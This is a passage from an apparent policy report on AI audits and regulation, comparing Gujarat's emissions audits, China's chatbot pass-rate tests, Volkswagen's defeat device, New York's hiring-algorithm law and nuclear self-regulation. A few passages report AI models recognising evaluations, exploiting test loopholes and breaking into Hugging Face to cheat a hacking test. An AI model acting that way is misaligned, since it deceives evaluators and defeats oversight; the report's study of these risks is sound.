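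In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so auditors could no longer gain clients by being lenient or lose them by being strict. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of negotiating a price with the plant. Soon after the audits, independent engineers visited a random sample of plants and repeated some measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

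Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they picked numbers that would pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from assigning the work to more honest auditors.

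The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could close a plant and tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. A legislature that adopted only the fixed fee, for instance, could not count on the same result.

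### Applying the lesson to AI

Illinois and both federal bills rule out payment that depends on an auditor's findings. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is not enough. Even without such a condition in the contract, an auditor who gave a plant a bad report could expect to lose next year's work. Illinois leaves this incentive in place by letting the developer choose its auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act does too, although its licensing rules and official checks should weaken the incentive.

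Legislators could copy the assignment and payment rules fairly easily. Assignment would be less random with three qualified auditors than with dozens, but developers still could not pick the most lenient one. The Illinois bill already requires large developers to share the cost of administering the Act, so the state could collect auditors' fees the same way. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a developer may not want an auditor that worked for its closest rival the previous year. Random assignment would at least prevent a developer from citing that concern to choose a friendly firm.

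Repeat checks would also work for the factual parts of an audit. A second team could confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported, that a safeguard was switched on at release, or that the logs of a containment test had no gaps. It could also rerun an evaluation and compare the scores. If auditors expected such checks on a random sample of their findings, they would have much less reason to accept a developer's account without verifying it.

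The accurate measurement that made the trial possible is the hardest part to transfer to AI. An engineer with a probe could measure the soot leaving a chimney and so prove that an auditor's number was false. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe with comparable accuracy. If two evaluators disagree, one may be lenient, or both may have made an honest judgement about a hard question.

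Waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs would not settle whether an evaluator's risk estimate is accurate. Suppose the evaluator puts a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1%, and the true figure is 1%. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe is about 99% on the evaluator's estimate and 90% on the true figure, so such a decade would do almost nothing to expose the tenfold error.

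For the same reason, a government could not safely pay AI auditors for accuracy on every question. It could reward them for getting checkable facts right, but they might then focus on those facts and neglect the more important question of whether the safeguards are good enough. The regulator could partly address this by planting a hidden flaw in a model and seeing which auditors find it. It would then have a known answer to check their work against, but only for the kinds of flaw it had thought to plant.

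## Numerical tests: China's rules for generative AI and Volkswagen's diesel cars

Governments can measure some of what they want from AI, as engineers measured soot in Gujarat. For instance, they can count how often a chatbot produces content the state forbids. China has set pass rates for this and lets companies run the tests themselves. These rates are a performance standard because companies choose how to reach them. Volkswagen's diesel cars show how such a standard can fail even when the limit is clear and the instruments are accurate.

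### Pass rates for chatbots

China's Interim Measures on generative AI require a security assessment but set no criteria for passing it. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provided numerical criteria in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment. A national standard with largely the same numbers, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its English translation is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

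Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern what the state calls socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting violence, and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medical information. The list combines political censorship with aims that most governments share.

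Each company writes its own banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and puts the questions to its model:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

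The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the others. The company must update all three banks at least once a month. For the safety test, people check one sample of answers and software checks another. The 90% rate applies to the model's raw output, so a company cannot meet it by adding a filter that removes bad answers before users see them.

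Without the third test, a company could pass the other two with a model that refused everything. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A model that refuses to answer whenever a user mentions Chinese politics would therefore fail.

The rules treat training data in a similar way. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then check at least 4,000 items from its training data by hand and find at least 96% of them clean. It must also use software to check at least a tenth of the data and find 98% of that portion clean.

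### One model, two attempts

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. In the first test, 930 of its 1,000 answers (93%) contain none of the listed safety risks, so it passes. It also passes the second test by refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), so it fails the third test for being too cautious.

The company retrains the chatbot to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 harmless questions (4%), but it also refuses only 282 of the dangerous ones (94%). That is one point below the minimum, so it fails again. To pass, the company has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Under the rules, the company can choose how to do this, for instance by using better training examples or cleaner data.

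Under the 2024 document, a company that files its service with the authorities submits an assessment report, which it can write itself or commission from an outside body. If it does its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal aspects must sign the report. A company that misses a requirement must explain why. It can argue that another method achieves the same safety, or describe how it plans to comply later. The report then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements. TC260 does not specify whether the authorities should accept such a filing.

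The 2025 standard is stricter on this point. An assessor marks a group of requirements as compliant only if the company achieves every expected result in that group, so the chatbot in the example would fail on output safety as a whole. However, the 95% and 5% refusal rates appear in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% rate is in the main text.

### What the numbers leave out

Little public evidence shows how Chinese companies reach these rates or how often they miss them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the Standardization Administration of China text, said it was unclear how far the state can enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they replace their models. Several of those companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu, helped draft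 the text.

A model can pass the test even if it fails every question on several risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on a particular risk, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave harmful answers to all the questions on three such risks, but did well on everything else, would still pass with about 92.5%. The test also counts all failures equally, whether the model insults somebody's home region or encourages terrorism.

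A company can also pass by luck. Suppose a model needlessly refuses 6% of harmless questions, just over the cap. In a random sample of 300 questions from a large bank, it would refuse 15 or fewer, and so pass, about 28% of the time. A company that drew five such samples and reported only the best would pass about 80% of the time.

Because the company writes the questions, it can make them easy or train the model on them. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the company uses the same questions for the final assessment, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

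The 2024 document sets no pass rate for the most severe dangers. It tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malicious software or help create biological or chemical weapons, but none of these has its own entry among the 31 risks. A model could therefore meet every number in the table and still be able to do all of them.

### A clear limit and a published test

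Volkswagen faced a much simpler standard. American law limited the amount of nitrogen oxides a car could emit per mile and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. To check compliance, a laboratory ran the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The sequence was public, so manufacturers knew exactly what their cars would have to do.

Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they found that they could not meet the limit with a car that enough people would want to buy. They wrote software that recognised the test's published sequence of speeds and ran the emissions controls fully during the test. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

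Around 2012, parts in some cars began to fail, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much strain on the exhaust system. In 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only after detecting a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, since a driver has no reason to steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the changes in cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update would fix durability and emissions problems.

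The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned and paid for the road tests that exposed the difference. A team at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars with portable equipment. The university's engine research centre says the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and that the project award was about $69,000 (CAFEE, 2019).

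*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported tests of the cars on five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed easily in a state laboratory, with the Jetta at roughly half the limit and the Passat lower still. The difference between the road and laboratory results was too large to ignore, although Thompson and colleagues cautioned that their conclusions applied only to those three cars.

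Volkswagen then spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, after earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. The $20 billion total was nearly 300,000 times the cost of the road tests, so expense was not a good reason for officials to leave such measurements to a charity.

### How the test shaped the cheating

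Regulators had seen something similar in the 1990s, when diesel truck engines had to pass a laboratory test at specified speeds and turning forces. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash describe how manufacturers programmed engines to meet the limit at those settings, then switch to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more once a truck had been on the open road for some time. The US Environmental Protection Agency sued the manufacturers in 1998. They disputed that they had broken the law but settled for $83 million. The engines had released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

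Coglianese and Nash conclude that the agency could easily have anticipated what Volkswagen did. In both cases the form of the cheating depended on the test, as the truck engines were clean at the settings the test measured and Volkswagen's cars were clean during the test. A more detailed test procedure would not have solved the problem, because when a procedure is fixed and public, extra detail gives software more to recognise.

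A test can mislead regulators even when nobody cheats. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese recalls that early American airbags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. Manufacturers met that requirement with airbags that inflated forcefully enough to kill children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. A Chinese company that honestly tunes its chatbot on its own questions could make the same kind of mistake if users ask about things the company did not anticipate.

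Another remedy is to make the test less predictable. American law already banned "defeat devices", which switch off emissions controls outside tests. For heavy engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test under conditions that a driver could expect in normal use. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the agency announced it would routinely screen for such devices, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen's settlement also required it to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating.

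### Do targets encourage people to lie?

A specific target also gives people a reason to misreport, even when little depends on meeting it. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds of a game in which they made words from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

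The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They believed nobody could compare their reports with their workbooks, but an extra round with a unique set of letters for each student let the researchers match the two. Students with a goal falsely claimed success in 11% of the rounds in which they had missed it, on average, compared with 3% for those told to do their best. The rate was 13% for students who were also offered the reward and 8% for those with the goal alone, so money was not the only motive. Students were especially likely to lie when they had narrowly missed the target. A company whose model refuses 94% of dangerous questions may be similarly tempted.

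There is much evidence that targets make people work harder. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that managers set too many goals and overlook the harm, but it accepts that hundreds of studies show specific, difficult goals improving performance. Earlier reviewers had examined nearly 400 studies, most of which focused on the benefits of such goals. In the word game, students with a goal made slightly more words, about 6 per round against 5.5, but the difference could have been due to chance.

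The 11% figure should not be applied to companies. The students were anonymous and risked no punishment, while Chinese managers sign their names to an assessment, but a company also has far more than $2 at stake. The experiment does suggest that targets need repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, which make lying riskier without removing the reason to work hard.

### Passing with two models that fail

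Companies can also game some standards without false reporting. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can see only a model's outputs, and a company that can randomly choose which of several models answers each question.

China's two refusal tests illustrate the problem, although the researchers do not discuss them. Suppose one model refuses 99% of dangerous questions but also 8% of harmless ones, which is above the 5% cap. A second refuses only 1% of harmless questions but just 93% of dangerous ones, which is below the 95% minimum. Each fails one test. If the company sends each question to one of the two models at random, with equal probability, the combined service refuses 96% of dangerous questions and 4.5% of harmless ones. It passes both tests even though the company has not improved either model.

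The same thing can happen when a standard concerns the group for which a model performs worst. Suppose a model must be right at least 70% of the time for both men and women. One model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another does the reverse. Each fails, but an even mixture of the two scores 75% for both groups and so passes.

A firm cannot meet a minimum for a single average by mixing models that each fall below it. If two models produce safe answers 85% and 88% of the time, any mixture of them has an average between those figures, which is below China's 90% minimum. Easy questions or a lucky sample could still help a firm pass.

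Singh and colleagues consider a regulator that charges an entry fee and grants licences whose value depends on the test evidence, so that a company expecting to fail would lose money and stay out of the market. They prove that such a scheme can exclude every company that breaks the standard while keeping every company that meets it only if any mixture of failing results also counts as failing. The set of failing results must also include its boundary. A checklist of separate requirements usually doesn't meet these conditions, even if each requirement would be sound alone.

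The regulator can treat all mixtures of failing results as failures. But a single, honestly built model might also refuse 96% of dangerous questions and 4.5% of harmless ones. A regulator that sees only outputs cannot tell this model from the mixture, so it would have to reject both. The regulator can instead combine the requirements into one weighted average, but this lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on another.

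How much the trick matters depends on the purpose of the standard. If China wants only to limit the total numbers of dangerous answers and needless refusals, a mixture that meets both limits achieves that. The trick matters more if the aim is for each user to get a model that works well for people like them, because in the second example half of the women's questions still go to a model that is right only 60% of the time.

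### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Volkswagen's cars did not, and AI models increasingly may not either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A few months later, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test and obtained information that would have helped them cheat on it.

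Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, and they left evidence that investigators could find. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it. A ban on defeat devices would then be hard to apply, because there might be no separate code to look for and no employee who knew what the model was doing. Managers could accurately report the test results without knowing that they were misleading.

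Regulators can copy the road tests to some extent. They could question a chatbot through ordinary user accounts, without warning the company, or check samples of real conversations if they can protect users' privacy. China's 2025 standard already requires companies to monitor their services after release and repeat their assessments after important updates, although the companies do both the monitoring and the assessments themselves.

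Checks of this kind suit frequent failures, such as discriminatory answers, but are much less useful for rare and severe ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted on most ordinary drives, so testing a couple of them was enough to reveal the problem. A model might help someone build a weapon in only one conversation among many millions, and a sample of everyday use would almost certainly miss it. A regulator has to test for that ability deliberately, and a deliberate test is easier for a model to recognise.

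## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: when firms decide whether they are covered

New York City's law addresses bias in hiring software, which is much easier to measure than the risk of a rare disaster. Employers can use ordinary hiring data to count how often their screening software favours men over women, or white applicants over Black ones. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to have an outside auditor measure this bias every year and to publish the results. But the law covers only some software, and an employer that decides its own software is exempt does not have to tell anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot know how many employers have broken the law.

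### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use statistics or machine learning to give people a score, label, ranking or recommendation. Before an employer uses one to screen people for a job or promotion in the city, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results online. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

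The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by dividing the share of its members who advance by the share in the most successful group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool advances 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is about 0.98. The auditor repeats this for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The lowest ratio in the city's example is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. They are under 1% of the applicants, so a real audit could omit them. A single result can change a small group's ratio a lot, and one more success would have raised this one to 0.90. But the exemption also means that applicants from the smallest groups may learn nothing from the audit.

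American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) tells employers that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. Local Law 144 therefore demands less than management-based regulation, which would also make employers plan how to reduce the bias. It relies on publicity to discourage people from applying to biased employers and to discourage employers from using biased tools.

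### How an employer can conclude that it is exempt

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two companies buy the same software for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives experience and a recruiter's opinion 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second weighs all three equally, so it needs no audit, even though the software has the same biases. If the second company used the score alone to discard half the applicants before a recruiter saw them, the law would apply because it also covers early screening, but a rejected applicant could not tell which of these ways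 the score had been used.

Many recruiters probably don't use fixed weights, in which case whether the law applies depends on how the employer describes its hiring process. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe companies that use technical designs, such as encryption, to try to move their data outside the scope of privacy laws. New York employers can do something similar by describing their hiring process differently, without changing any software.

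The case for the narrow definition is that it spares employers from auditing minor tools and gives them a reason to rely less on software when making decisions. Illinois took a different approach in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect, apparently whether or not the software outweighed other criteria.

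### Searching 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a determined job seeker could find out. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study, and leading internship providers. They then excluded companies with no presence near New York and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest.

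In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for a bias audit and a notice telling applicants about the tool. They recorded anything that might qualify. The researchers then checked what the students had recorded and emailed the employers in case the students had missed something.

The researchers found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The audit rate of about 5% may be too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers deliberately included some that they knew had published audits.

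But the other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. An employer might have used no such tool, or one it considered exempt. It might have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. It might never have heard of the law, still have been looking for an auditor, or have decided to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the law required anything of the employer. They could count the employers that had complied, but could not estimate how many had not, or whether hiring tools were becoming less biased.

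The employers' replies did little to settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that company's behaviour, but whether its hiring became fairer depends on how biased its recruiters are, which nobody has to audit.

### Why a bad audit might stay private

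The published audits are a poor guide to how biased hiring software is in general. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), some people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

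An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue. The fines for using one unaudited tool every day could reach about $547,500 a year. If the employer sees a 1% chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most $5,475. If publishing would raise its chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by one percentage point, the expected cost of publishing would be $10,000. A safe harbour against lawsuits over what employers disclose would reduce this incentive, but it could also deprive victims of discrimination of evidence.

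In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects. But that December, New York State wrote such claims into its human rights law, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer in the city can therefore still expect a bad ratio to be used against it.

### What the state auditors found

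The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know. In testimony on a city council bill, DCWP said it had not received many complaints and described its approach as "education-first".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly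 broken the law. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies itself and identified one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. A formal investigation might not have confirmed all of them. But DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, so its review was probably too superficial to catch them.

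All 32 companies had already published audits, and DCWP had found their names in lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review could therefore show how many employers without a published audit were required to publish one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more technical help, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Without these steps, DCWP is likely to keep missing employers that have published nothing.

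The law probably does not prevent such a search. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The law's text partly supports the Comptroller, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court without first receiving a complaint.

### A more aggressive department

DCWP became much more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani planned to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and that in September the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims under the city's delivery-worker laws,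 which shows that the department can pursue large companies when it has a strong case.

On 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies warned that companies cannot escape responsibility for a violation by blaming an algorithm, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The warning may help against an employer that blames a vendor's software for discrimination, but it doesn't change which tools need an audit, and an employer can still argue that its tool is exempt. A council bill from May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with its own complaints website (Hoodline, 2026). The site would make complaining easier, but applicants would still have to know that an employer had used a tool on them.

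### When procedures stand in for results

DCWP's review of the 32 companies resembles a pattern that the sociologist Lauren Edelman described in *Working Law* (2016). Civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but did not specify how employers could prove they had complied. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and diversity offices, which lawyers and personnel managers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

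Edelman and colleagues tested this account in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred to such procedures more over time, especially when a case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe directly. Judges and regulators may face this problem even more often with AI, because they can read a company's documents far more easily than they can examine its models.

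In New York, the published audits are the most likely cases of symbolic compliance. An employer can post a weak audit, keep using the same tool, and satisfy a regulator that checks little more than whether the document exists. Employers that published nothing may have avoided the law, broken it or never been subject to it. Edelman's pattern could also appear in Connecticut starting in October 2027, when a new law will let evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination cases. The law could reward employers that test seriously, but only if judges examine how they tested.

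*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff who work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. It found that awareness of these problems had grown and that the work had become more professional and routine. But staff often lacked the training and management support to do it well, and the guidelines and software they received often did not suit their product. This suggests that a new rule is more likely to change a product if the company already has trained staff with the authority to act on what they find. Without them, the company may be able to do little more than complete the required form.

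Deng and colleagues recommend that lawmakers put real accountability ahead of procedure and write rules that companies can carry out. They note that companies that expect regulation may start building expertise before any law takes effect. However, most of the evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so the evidence is better at showing what staff think helps or hinders them than which rules reduce harm.

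### What carries over to frontier developers

Coverage should be a smaller problem for laws on frontier AI. New York City has many employers, and DCWP cannot easily learn which of them use hiring software. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so officials can ask each of them whether it is covered. The usual tests, computing power and revenue, are also harder to dispute than how much weight a recruiter gives a score. But Yew and Judge cite research on how developers might get around computing thresholds by using federated learning, which spreads training across separate machines or datasets.

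Once a developer is covered, it often still decides whether a particular duty applies, such as outside testing under the EU's Code of Practice or incident reporting in California. If officials receive no report, they may not know whether nothing happened or the developer decided that the event did not count as an incident.

Wright and colleagues recommend defining hiring tools by what they do, regardless of how employers say they use them, and collecting all audits in one public place. A legislature could also require a company to record why it thinks a duty does not apply and show that record to officials on request. This would let officials question decisions that companies now make without telling them. It would burden thousands of small employers, but frontier developers could do it easily.

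Catastrophic risk is also harder to measure than bias in hiring. Relying on complaints would work even worse than it has in New York, because a dangerous model may have no victims before it causes a catastrophe. Until then, a developer's own employees are the people most likely to know that it has wrongly exempted itself.

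## Nuclear power and chemicals: holding rival firms to a common safety goal

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up a scheme to police its own safety. The American chemical industry did the same after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Nuclear companies let inspectors into every plant, and a federal regulator oversaw them. Chemical companies reported on themselves for years, and in that time the scheme's members apparently cut their pollution no faster than other firms. Comparing the two schemes helps show whether rivals pursue a shared goal because they feel part of a group, or only when neglecting it has consequences for them.

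### A duty does not need a shared purpose

A law can place each of several rival firms under a duty that serves a collective end, even if those firms cannot come to want that end for its own sake. A driver who cares nothing about road safety may still obey the speed limit to avoid a fine, and the roads become safer if most drivers do the same. Similarly, a law could order every chemical company to cut its toxic emissions by a fifth. Each company would know its own share, and officials could punish any company that missed it. The companies' directors would not need to care about clean air, though legislators would.

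Philosophers have asked whether a company can adopt a goal as its own. *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility* (Altner, 2022) cites Samsung's public apology for a faulty phone, which mentioned the company's mission, promises and responsibility. Many philosophers take such language literally when a group has a hierarchy and a settled way of making decisions. They argue that such a group can act rationally and morally, so others can hold it responsible. Altner adds that a company is also like a tool, which people create for a set purpose and can redesign or break up if it stops serving that purpose. So a utility's managers might make safety one of its goals, but its owners might replace them for spending too much on it. An industry is less like a single agent than a company is, because it has no board that decides for every firm unless the firms create one.

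However, a duty depends on enforcement, and inspectors cannot check everything a company does. A company that valued safety for its own sake would take care even when unobserved, so a shared identity could be valuable even though the law can work without one.

### Why rivals leave safety to each other

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why members of a group often fail to provide something they all want. If everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, each member does better by leaving the work to the others. King and Lenox (2000) summarise the theory in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, writing that large groups need sanctions to overcome this problem. In a small group, one or two members may value the result enough to contribute more than their share. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that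 it had reason to join a common scheme even if other firms took advantage.

Firms have a *shared fate* when one firm's failure harms all its rivals, whether or not they feel like a group. This does not solve Olson's problem, but it gives firms a stronger reason to police their rivals than to restrain themselves. Suppose 26 companies run reactors, and a serious accident at any of them would cost each company $500 million in new rules and lost public support. One company could spend $10 million on training that makes an accident at its plant one percentage point less likely. Leaving aside damage to the plant itself, the training saves that company an expected $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), which is less than it costs. But it saves the 26 companies an expected $130 million in total. The other 25 therefore have good reason to make this company pay for the training, and a guaranteed penalty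 of more than $5 million for skipping it would be enough.

Other theorists doubt that people always calculate this way. In *team reasoning*, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, a person asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", works out the best plan for the group, and does their part in it. Managers who reasoned like this would pay for the training because it saves the group 13 times its cost. But they would have to identify with the industry, and would usually want some assurance that their rivals did too.

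The philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes acting together as a *joint commitment*. People who have agreed to do something together cannot individually release themselves from the commitment, and each has the standing to rebuke anyone who drops out. If rival firms were committed in this way, they would criticise a careless member, and its managers would accept that they owed the others an explanation. Olson's theory predicts that the managers would ignore the criticism unless it harmed their interests.

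A third approach, the sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg's *goal-framing theory*, allows for both kinds of motive. People want to feel good, to gain money or other resources, and to do what is right. At any moment, one of these goals is dominant and shapes what they notice, while the others strengthen or weaken it. Etienne's *Compliance theory* uses this idea to explain how motives for obeying regulations interact, instead of just adding them together. After a bad financial quarter, a plant manager who normally takes pride in safety might start to see maintenance mainly as a cost. The theory therefore suggests that competition can override rivals' good intentions even when they are sincere.

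### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. INPO evaluates plants, accredits training and shares lessons from accidents and near misses. The utilities fund it, and their executives sit on its board. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an advisory council of 9 to 15 people from outside INPO's membership, including scientists, educators and business executives.

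INPO's first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the US Navy's nuclear programme, which had an exceptional safety record. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, INPO's emphasis on plants finding and correcting their own faults reflects the navy's influence. The Academy also attributes INPO's effectiveness to its contact with workers, managers and senior executives, which makes bad news more likely to reach the top of a company.

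By the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 66 sites with 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, each inspection lasts five to six weeks, and inspections are 24 months apart. INPO also rates each plant, and its president has traditionally shown the ratings to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive with a poorly rated plant is embarrassed in front of peers who know the business and who could themselves suffer for that plant's mistakes.

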